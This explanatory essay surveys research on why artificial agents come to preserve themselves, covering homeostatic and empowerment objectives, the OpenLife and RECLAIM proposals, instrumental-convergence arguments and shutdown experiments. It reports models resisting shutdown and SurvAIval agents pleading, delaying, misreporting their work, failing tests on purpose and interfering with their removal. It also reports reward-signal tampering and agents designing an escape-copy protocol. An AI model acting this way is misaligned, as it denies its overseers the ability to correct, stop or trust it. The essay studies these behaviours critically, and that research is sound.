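$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t = d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t d(H_{t+1}) - \gamma^n d(H_n)$$

Yoshida and colleagues consider paths that end at the set point, where the last term is zero. Maximizing reward is then the same as minimizing the total discounted deviation. Without discounting, the total reward would be d(H₀) by any route, so the agent would gain nothing by reaching the set point sooner.

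Because the agent looks ahead, it can act before anything goes wrong. In one simulation, a bell rang before each spell of cold. The animal learned to shiver at the bell, which raised its temperature slightly above the set point and offset the cold that followed. This more than satisfies both clauses of Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity.

The last term in the equation determines how much the agent loses by dying. If it starves with a drive of 1, it loses as much as if it had stayed that hungry forever. If someone turns it off when it is full, it loses nothing, and even does slightly better than if it had stayed on, because a living agent keeps getting hungry. A need for energy therefore doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. A hungry agent has one, since it would miss the reward for its next meal, but the designer could feed it before turning it off.

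The reward also depends on a reading that the agent may be able to falsify. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, notes that a target with a set point is in one sense more stable than a reward with no upper limit. But *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) shows that a standard learner will still tamper with a homeostatic signal, even when the reward from that signal has a proven upper limit. For example, a robot that learned to hold its fuel gauge at "full" would receive the maximum reward until it ran out of fuel.

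### Bodies that can fail

Christov-Moore and colleagues want the stakes to lie in the agent's body. They first call an agent sensitive to some part of the world if that part can change the agent's sensors, actuators or policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. They call an agent mortal if its world contains terminal states from which it cannot recover and from which no outside reset will restore it. Their other terms describe an agent's relation to those states.

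- Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states.
- Health is the probability that the agent will keep its integrity over some period.
- Vulnerability is the extent to which changes in the agent's sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely.

A warehouse robot whose lens is scratched by grit is sensitive to grit, and it is vulnerable to grit if poor vision makes it more likely to drive down the stairs. Its health over the next month might drop from 0.99 to 0.9 while every part still works. It loses its integrity when it tips over the top step, a moment before it breaks. Health defined in this way measures distance from the viability boundary more directly than empowerment or surprisal does, but like the viability kernel, it requires a list of states to avoid.

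With homeostasis alone, the robot would only keep its battery charged and its lens clean. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this is not enough in an open-ended world, where neither the robot nor its designer can list the dangers in advance. In their view, the best preparation for unknown problems is to keep control over as much as possible for as long as possible, and they use long-horizon empowerment to measure that control. This would give even a robot with a full battery a reason to find the second charger. They conclude that empowerment in such an agent includes a drive for self-preservation, because a terminal state removes every option.

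As the scarcity experiment showed, this holds only if the horizon is shorter than the agent's longest possible life. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest maximising empowerment over several timescales. This would help because the shorter horizons would still favour staying alive. They also list ways to build vulnerability into a simulation, such as tying the sharpness of an agent's senses to its energy or disturbing its neural network when it is tired. They report no experiments of their own.

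### From looking after oneself to looking after others

Christov-Moore and colleagues then argue that an agent which looks after itself in this way can come to care for others. One practical reason is that other agents can open up or close off its options, and over a long period agents that cooperate can usually reach more futures than agents that fight. Helping another agent stay capable is therefore a way to protect one's own options. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent that treats empowerment as zero-sum may gain in the short term by restricting others, but say that this is often a mistake in a world where losses are irreversible.

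Whether it is a mistake depends on what the other party contributes. The agent in the nest has a one-step empowerment of 0.9 bits when the designer turns it off in one step out of ten. If it would break down in one step out of five without the designer's repairs, its empowerment without the designer would be 0.8 bits, so it does better to keep the designer. If it then learns to repair itself and breaks down in only one step out of twenty, its empowerment without the designer rises to 0.95 bits, and it does better alone, even though the designer's welfare has not changed.

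A robot that cares for people because they are useful to it will also care least for those who have little to offer. Christov-Moore and colleagues open their paper with eldercare, but a bedridden patient adds few options to a robot's future and takes up much of its time.

Their other reason is that they see no sharp line between self and surroundings, since an agent controls even its own body imperfectly. Anything that coordinates reliably with the agent, including another agent, may become part of what it treats as itself. This would explain why people warm to those who mimic them or move in time with them. But reliability and welfare can conflict. For example, a sedated patient is more predictable than one who wanders the corridors at night, but may be worse off.

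The most relevant experiments are in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). In the simplest one, an agent called the possessor can either eat or pass food to a partner that has no other source of food. Each agent has high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step. The possessor's drive is −ln p, where p is the preferred probability of its current energy level, 0.95 for high and 0.05 for low. The drive in this case is therefore a surprisal, equal to 0.05 when the possessor is well fed and 3.00 when it is hungry.

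A possessor that regulated only its own energy rarely shared. Letting it observe the partner's energy made no difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to its own, at half weight:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Feeding a hungry partner now lowers the possessor's drive by 1.47. A possessor that could also observe its partner's energy passed food more often when the partner was hungry. In a larger world, where the possessor had to infer the partner's state from an outward expression, coupled pairs survived for more than 2,000 steps on average and uncoupled pairs for about 350.

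Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these results in support of their account, but the results count against the idea that shared danger is enough for agents to learn to help each other. A run ended for both agents if either stayed hungry for ten steps. In another version, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Agents without the coupling still did not learn to help.

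The test is not conclusive, however, because the reward measured changes in drive, so a well-fed possessor lost no reward when its partner starved and the run ended. That outcome might have counted as a loss for an agent that maximised its long-horizon empowerment, but nobody has tested this.

The weight of the coupling also determines who eats first when both agents are hungry. Eating lowers the possessor's drive by 2.94 and sharing lowers it by 1.47, so the possessor eats first. Food never ran out in these worlds, and the partner usually waited only one more turn. If there had been only one meal left, the partner would have starved. A designer would have to set the weight above 1 to make the possessor share first.

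### Language models that pay their own way

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to give agents in the real world something to lose. They set up six agents built on large language models: two on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a smaller local model. The agents had long-term memory, internet access and accounts on social platforms, but no assigned task. Every call to the language model cost money from the agent's budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death. The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

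The budget did affect the agents' behavior. Early on, a timer woke the first agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name "sami" and rewrote its identity file as a message to whichever version of itself woke up next. Other agents moved from posting in bulk, which readers ignored, to writing for platforms that suited them better.

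The trial started with a fixed balance of $600, and no agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger bought a book of sami's essays for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned independently. Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure both to the agents and to the internet, where sign-up checks and phone verification keep out anyone who isn't human. They also observe that a language model that handles a given problem well is much worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to keep running.

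It is hard to tell how much the budget contributed to the agents' concern with survival. Their software included a default instruction that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed it and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what emerged from what the new wording suggested. A comparison would need agents with the new wording and no budget, and agents with the old wording and a budget.

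The trial also didn't test selection, because the researchers paid for agents that failed and changed the agents' tools and prompts along the way, often at the agents' request.

### Units that dissolve

Selection is the whole mechanism in a proposal by Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*. Zare wants AI research to move from optimising systems to growing them, a change the paper calls the OMEGA Shift, and names the proposed design RECLAIM. It consists of a grid on which small neural networks, or units, live on streams of data. Each unit starts with between 5 and 50 nodes and predicts what data will arrive next. Its energy E changes at each step according to

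$$E(t+1)=E(t)+\alpha\,C\,V-\beta K-m,\qquad C=\frac{V_{\text{in}}}{V_{\text{repr}}}\,e^{-\text{error}}$$

V is the volume of data processed, K the resources used to process it and m a fixed deduction for upkeep. C is higher when the unit predicts accurately and uses few active nodes (V_repr) relative to the size of its input (V_in). The constants α and β set the conversion rates. A unit dissolves when its energy reaches zero. If it has enough energy, typically twice its starting amount, it can make a mutated copy of itself and split the energy with it.

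For example, let V and V_in be 10, let α and β be 1, and let upkeep use 5 units of energy per step. A unit that has five active nodes, uses 8 for processing and has an error of 0.2 gains 16.4 and uses 13, so it grows. With an error of 1, it gains only 7.4, and if it started with 20, it would run out of energy in four steps.

Active inference agents have the objective of minimising free energy, but the units in RECLAIM are given no such objective. Zare argues that accurate, economical prediction amounts roughly to low free energy, so the units that happen to achieve it persist. The design would turn Friston's principle, which describes whatever persists, into the rules of an artificial world. Zare concedes that the researcher sets these rules and that the energy equation is formally a selection criterion, much like the fitness function in other evolutionary programs.

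The paper claims that this removes the usual opportunity for reward hacking, because the equation isn't a stand-in for something people want. But people do want intelligence from it, and the equation may favour something cruder. In the example, a unit with a single active node, an error of 1 and a processing cost of 1 would gain 36.8 and use 6, far outdoing the accurate unit. Zare anticipates this problem and tries to rule it out by requiring α × V_in × e^(−error) to be less than the upkeep. The example meets this condition, since 3.7 is less than 5, but the condition fails to rule out the crude unit because it omits the factor V. Raising the upkeep enough to starve the crude unit would also starve the accurate one, so Zare would need a harsher penalty for errors.

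No one has reported running RECLAIM yet. Zare lists six predictions for a planned experiment, including that units will specialise and will learn to avoid random noise. If RECLAIM works, the units should be good at surviving whatever has killed their ancestors, which may not include being shut down by the researcher. Like the birds on islands without predators, units that had never lost relatives to a shutdown would have no evolved reason to avoid one. Repeated, selective shutdowns could change that if the units could influence which of them the researcher removed.

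### Whether a simulated agent can be precarious

A RECLAIM unit dissolves because a line of code deletes it when its energy reaches zero. Without that line, the unit would continue with negative energy, whereas a bacterium needs no such rule to die. The unit is not precarious by Nave's criterion, which requires a system's parts to rebuild one another, because the computer keeps the unit's numbers in memory until an instruction changes them. Zare uses "autopoietic" only to mean that a unit's continued existence depends on its own activity, and does not claim that the unit makes its own substrate.

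An OpenLife agent stops when its budget runs out, but its memory files can stay on a disk. The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" protocol for when a host machine fails. The other agents would confirm the failure and then allow an encrypted copy of the agent to move elsewhere. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state as one that no outside reset can reverse, so an agent with a working backup isn't mortal by their definition.

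One way to give an artificial agent something to lose is to make it impossible to back up. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) develops Geoffrey Hinton's idea that a program could be inseparable from the hardware that runs it. Ordinary software is "immortal" because people can copy it to another machine. In a mortal computer, what the system has learned lies in the physical quirks of one device and disappears with it. The practical attraction is lower energy use. In a conventional computer, moving data between a processor and separate memory chips can take nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic, and a device that computes inside its memory avoids most of that energy use.

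Mortal hardware gives an agent something irreplaceable, but the agent may not have to do anything to keep it. A wax cylinder with the only recording of a song is mortal in this sense, and it needs only a cool shelf. Ororbia and Friston therefore add that the system should regulate and maintain itself in an environment that could destroy it, a requirement that would make the system precarious.

Kiefer also thinks hardware matters, for a different reason. A digital computer works by suppressing the random fluctuations in its circuits, so that each element is clearly a 0 or a 1. Kiefer argues that in living things such fluctuations feed into what the whole organism does, and that this makes its motivation its own. He compares a digital agent to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire is real but anything bright would carry the message equally well. On this view, a simulated agent has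 no desires, however lifelike its objective, but a computer that used physical noise to represent its uncertainty might have simple ones.

Kiefer's requirement differs from Nave's test of constraint closure, and a machine could pass either one without the other. A noisy chip of the kind Kiefer describes might never replace any of its parts, in which case it would fail Nave's test. A factory whose robots rebuilt one another under the control of ordinary digital computers would satisfy constraint closure but fail Kiefer's requirement.

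In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), including Friston, set a weaker requirement. They argue that an artificial agent's internal states can be abstract, as long as they follow their own dynamics, stay fairly stable and provide the agent's basic reward. This is enough for their purpose, which is to build agents that switch goals sensibly when a need becomes urgent. Meeting these conditions doesn't show that anything is at stake for the agent, because the designer chooses the variables and the range of values that counts as viable.

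A program could contain simulated molecules that build and repair one another, and the pattern they form could have organisational closure. A defender of simulation could add that real cells also depend on physical laws they do nothing to maintain. But the computer would keep each simulated molecule in existence without any work by the pattern, and the molecule would decay only if someone programmed it to. Simulated precariousness is therefore always a rule that someone has added, and someone can remove it without changing the agent. That seems a good reason to say the stakes still belong to the designer, but not to expect different behaviour, since the empowered agent in the nest would block the entrance whether or not it had anything real to lose.

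### More trustworthy or harder to stop

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect vulnerable agents to be easier to trust. Such agents would understand human needs because they shared some of them, and would have a stake in the world they depended on. They would also avoid irreversible actions, having learned that these permanently remove options. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because of shared priorities.

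In the argument from irreversibility, a change is more irreversible the more time and energy it takes to undo, so a terminal state is infinitely irreversible for the agent. An agent that learned to avoid reckless gambles for this reason would avoid its own permanent shutdown most strongly, which is awkward if a person wants to turn it off.

Masumori and colleagues suggest that dependence can restrain self-concern. OpenLife's agents relied on budgets, platforms, other agents and human helpers, and the researchers saw no attempts to seize resources, escalate conflicts harmfully or escape containment. But people monitored the agents and could halt any of them, and the agents couldn't pay their own bills, so they may only have lacked the means to do these things. The result is also weak evidence of how agents would behave if they no longer needed the people who look after them.

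There is already some evidence of self-preservation in ordinary language models, however. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found it in 26.4 per cent of test episodes across 15 models, and the agents concerned often blocked the outcome wanted by the person they worked for. Deliberately adding a metabolism would give such agents another reason to block it.

Kiefer holds that agency does not require unconditional self-preservation, and compares rigidly maintaining one's own structure to cancer. Living things change their own goals and sometimes sacrifice themselves. But his notion of alignment is so general that he accepts it makes plankton "deeply aligned" with human beings, which leaves open whether a living machine would agree with people about anything in particular. He says that anyone creating complex synthetic life should be very cautious and have an extremely good reason.

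Yoshida and Man's equation suggests that designers could separate care from self-concern. The possessor shares food because of the term for its partner's drive, and that term would have the same effect on an agent with no needs. A care robot could respond to a patient's hunger without being hungry itself. If it also had to keep its battery charged, a reward based on changes in drive would let it do so while leaving it nothing to lose from a shutdown at full charge. Nobody has yet tested whether a trained agent with such a reward would let someone turn it off.

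## Self-preservation that comes from goals or training

An agent that maximizes empowerment resists being turned off, whatever its other tasks, because its empowerment is 0 bits when it is off. But an agent can resist shutdown even if its objective has no term for survival. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver 100 parcels. If someone turns it off after the fortieth, it can't deliver the rest, so staying on is a means to its goal. Or the robot may have learned during training to protect itself, although nobody intended this and the habit may serve no goal.

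### Staying on as a means to an end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known version of the instrumental argument in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives". In the paper's announcement, Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defines drives as tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. The word can be misleading because these drives come from other goals, whereas a self-preservation drive in the stricter sense comes from the objective itself.

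Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. Avoiding shutdown is one way to do this, so they are likely to avoid shutdown.

A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, supports the first step. If shutdown is an absorbing state, an agent does better on average by avoiding it under most reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can either settle permanently in one of nine rooms or be shut down, and a programmer picks the reward for each of these ten outcomes at random. Shutdown has the highest reward one time in ten, so nine times in ten the agent does better by staying on. But developers don't pick rewards at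 random, so we can't infer from the theorem how often a real agent will resist shutdown.

Thorstad objects to the second step. An agent may have many goals, and what helps with one may harm another. Suppose each parcel is worth 1 point to the robot, and obeying its owner's request to stop is worth 80. With 60 parcels left, staying on would still help with deliveries, but the robot would score higher by stopping. If obeying were worth only 40 points, it would score higher by resisting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad notes that money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare.

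The objection shows that the argument has a gap, but not that its conclusion is false. Omohundro had already allowed that something might counteract the drives. The disagreement is about how likely an agent is to have goals that counteract them, and how much weight it would give those goals.

Elliott Thornley proved a more formal result, which Thorstad also examines. Under six conditions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it stays on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button, and one that expects a worse outcome will press the button itself. One condition is that the agent does not mind whether it has tampered with the button, as long as the results are the same. Thorstad contrasts this with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. A robot with similar preferences would keep working until someone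 told it to stop.

### Resistance in language models

Developers train language models to predict text, then reward them for responses and completed tasks that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Neither stage scores models on empowerment or expected free energy, but some of the resulting models resist shutdown.

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) avoided shutdown and went on to further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less in the OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4.

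When researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the shutdown was to wipe the models and install a more capable system, which should have increased resistance in a model with a survival drive. The result is consistent with models trying to finish their assignment under unclear instructions. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) draws a similar conclusion from several laboratories' experiments, attributing the behaviour to the pursuit of goals by agents with tools and situational awareness.

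Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of situations in SurvAIval. They count as self-preservation any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses an agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason for it. In a typical scenario, a simulated human raises a problem, and the agent learns from its tools that the right response would lead to its deactivation. The human then leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more. In one scenario, the agent works in a hospital pharmacy and has to report a fault in its own dose checks.

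The benchmark has 142 scenarios. In 46 of them, all eight pressures towards self-preservation are high. For example, the agent faces permanent deletion, and nobody will review what it did. The other 96 are variants of twelve of these scenarios, each with one pressure lowered. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Ai2. They used a language model to judge each agent's behaviour, and fixed rules to check from the record of its actions whether the outcome the human needed had happened.

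| Form of self-preservation | What the agent does | Share of self-preservation episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Argues, pleads or proposes an alternative that keeps it running | 72% |
| Delay | Puts off the step or hands the decision back to the human | 61% |
| Covert | Misreports what it found or did, or performs badly on purpose | 36% |
| Intervention | Interferes with whatever would remove it | 19% |

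An episode can show more than one form. In 70 per cent of the self-preservation episodes, the outcome the human needed never happened. In 35 per cent, the agent promised to take the necessary step but didn't, so someone reading only the conversation would have thought it had complied.

The models' rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, had one of the lowest. Agents resisted most often, in 69 per cent of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing power. Accepting shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision by how often agents resisted.

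### What the rates show about a drive

These figures don't measure how often agents protect themselves in ordinary use, because the scenarios put them under unusual pressure. The definition also includes some behaviour that looks cautious. In 43 per cent of its self-preservation episodes, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision. Without those episodes, the model's rate would be about 35 per cent.

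Zhang and colleagues measured the pressures with twelve scenarios that all follow a similar plot, and one model played every human. Most models ran each scenario only twice. Two of the three models with saved reasoning called nearly every episode a test, though they still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of the episodes with saved reasoning.

Agents gave their own fate as the main reason in 37 per cent of self-preservation episodes, or about one in ten of all episodes. In other episodes, they cited the task or the people who depended on it. Stated reasons can be incomplete. In 35 episodes, gpt-oss-120b's private reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but the model told the human this in only 17 of them.

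Better evidence comes from pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. That difference suggests that some agents act against a change because it affects them. In another pair, however, a coding agent that had to delete its own memory showed self-preservation in 10 per cent of episodes, and in 54 per cent when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Most of the resistance in the clinic scenario therefore seems to have protected the clinic rather than the agent.

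Even the knowledge test doesn't show why an agent's own deletion affects its behaviour. The agent might need to survive to achieve some other goal, or it might be imitating the many fictional machines in its training data that fear being switched off. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that only plays such a character can still do real harm once it has tools.

### How a means can become an end

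Training might also turn instrumental self-preservation into something closer to a drive. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study systems that learn what to reward from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may mistake a means for an end and learn that she likes their taste.

They show that even a slight mistake of this kind can have severe effects. Suppose an agent has to wait about 100 steps, pass through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1, and then reach a goal with a reward of 20 before the wait begins again. This earns about 0.2 points per step. People value the unpleasant state because it leads to the goal, so its learned reward might wrongly be 1 instead of −1. The agent then collects the most learned reward by staying in that state forever, where its true reward is −1 per step.

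People also value an assistant staying on as a means of getting work done. If they approve of assistants that keep working for this reason, a reward learned from their approval could start to favour staying on for its own sake. This is a conjecture, since the three-state example does not involve shutdown.

### Empowerment in an ideal agent

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideal reward-seeking agent also maximises a form of empowerment, so it seeks power for its own sake as well as for the reward that power brings.

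The ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of AIXI's planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, that predicts its own future actions. It then picks the action with the highest value Q, assuming that it will afterwards behave as ζ predicts. Hayashi and Takahashi use a version with an extra term, which maximises

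$$Q(a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\zeta(a)}$$

where π*(a) is the probability that the best policy would take action a, ζ(a) is the probability that the agent predicts, and λ is the term's weight. Averaged over the best policy's actions, the logarithm is the divergence between the best policy and the agent's prediction of itself. If the best policy always turns left and ζ gives left a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.69 nats. When ζ rises to 0.99, the divergence falls to 0.01.

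Hayashi and Takahashi describe the term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but Catt and colleagues' definition doesn't contain it. The term's sign is also a problem. If the best policy turns left with a probability of 0.9, the agent predicts 0.5, and λ is positive, the term subtracts 0.59λ from the score for left and adds 1.61λ to the score for right, which steers the agent away from the better action. Hayashi and Takahashi's appendix makes λ positive in one place and negative in another.

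They connect the term to empowerment through an estimate called variational empowerment. Because exact empowerment is hard to compute, a program can instead try to guess from an outcome which actions led to it:

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\text{average error of the guesses}$$

where the error is a divergence. Hayashi and Takahashi equate this error with the divergence between π* and ζ. As Self-AIXI learns, they argue, the divergence falls to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

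But the error can fall to zero without the agent moving somewhere with more empowerment, because the error measures only how accurate the estimate is. Suppose all the reward is in the nest, where empowerment is 1 bit, and none is in the field, where it is 1.8 bits. The best policy is to stay in the nest. Self-AIXI learns to predict that it will stay there, so the divergence disappears even though the agent remains where empowerment is lower.

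The convergence proof covers less than Hayashi and Takahashi need. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's if Self-AIXI's behaviour meets a condition, which they conjecture holds in all but exotic cases. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid that condition by adding random exploration, but their agent only comes within a chosen margin of the best reward. Both results concern reward, and two policies can earn the same reward even if only one of them resists being switched off.

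Hayashi and Takahashi also argue informally that if two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent that seeks only reward might be indifferent between them, whereas one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more options. This is true, but it assumes that the agent seeks empowerment. *Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a purely curious AI scientist that acquires equipment and computing power. But the scientist acquires the equipment to satisfy its curiosity, so its motive for acquiring power is instrumental after all.

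Even a sound proof about Self-AIXI would not apply directly to trained models. Hayashi and Takahashi assume unlimited computing power and memory, and an agent whose hypotheses include the true environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI also does not treat itself as part of its environment. A language model, however, runs on computers that someone can unplug. And if ideal intelligence alone led to power-seeking, that would not explain why SurvAIval's rates differ so much between models from one developer.

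### Telling the sources apart

The most direct test is to make self-protection useless for the agent's goal. If the parcel robot protects itself only to deliver parcels, it should stop resisting once it has delivered the last one, or if another robot is ready to deliver the rest. It should even switch itself off if that would help. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes such a case, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the other can pursue the goal alone. An agent with a built-in drive to protect itself would keep doing so in all these cases.

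SurvAIval contains a mild version of this test. With all the pressures high, agents showed self-preservation in 30 per cent of episodes. The rate fell to 22 per cent when someone or something else could cover the work, and to 25 per cent when a better successor was available. The goal of finishing the task therefore explains at most part of the behaviour, though agents may have had other goals, such as protecting people, that shutdown still threatened.

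Another test is to offer the agent a choice between being replaced by an exact copy and having its goals changed. An instrumental agent should accept the copy, which will pursue the same goal, and resist the change. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro explains that a system whose goals are changed might spend its whole future acting badly by the standard of its present goals. An agent that maximizes empowerment should accept the change of goals, which would leave its empowerment the same. It should resist replacement, which would end its influence unless its model counted the copy's actions as its own.

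In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) proposes a statistical method for distinguishing agents that have survival as their objective from agents that need it only to earn rewards, even when both behave the same way. Altman trained a small network on the movements of both kinds of agents in a simulated grid. The method measures how strongly two halves of the network's hidden units depend on each other, on the theory that a real survival objective produces stronger dependence.

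The scores separated the two groups perfectly on a grid of 100 squares. On a grid of 2,500 squares, the difference almost vanished, and in a simulated corridor it was slightly reversed. The method also misclassified 40 to 75 per cent of agents that imitated the survival-seekers. A more basic problem is that Altman's equations have no term linking one hidden unit to another, so the two halves are independent given the network's input. The score can therefore measure only how random the units in one half are.

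None of these tests shows whether self-preservation was learned, because training can produce it as a means, as an end, or as a habit that appears only in familiar situations. To find its source, researchers would have to change the training. They could train two copies of a model, one of them without stories about machines that resist shutdown, and put both through the same scenarios after the models had finished their tasks. If only the copy trained on the stories still resisted shutdown, the stories would be the likely source.
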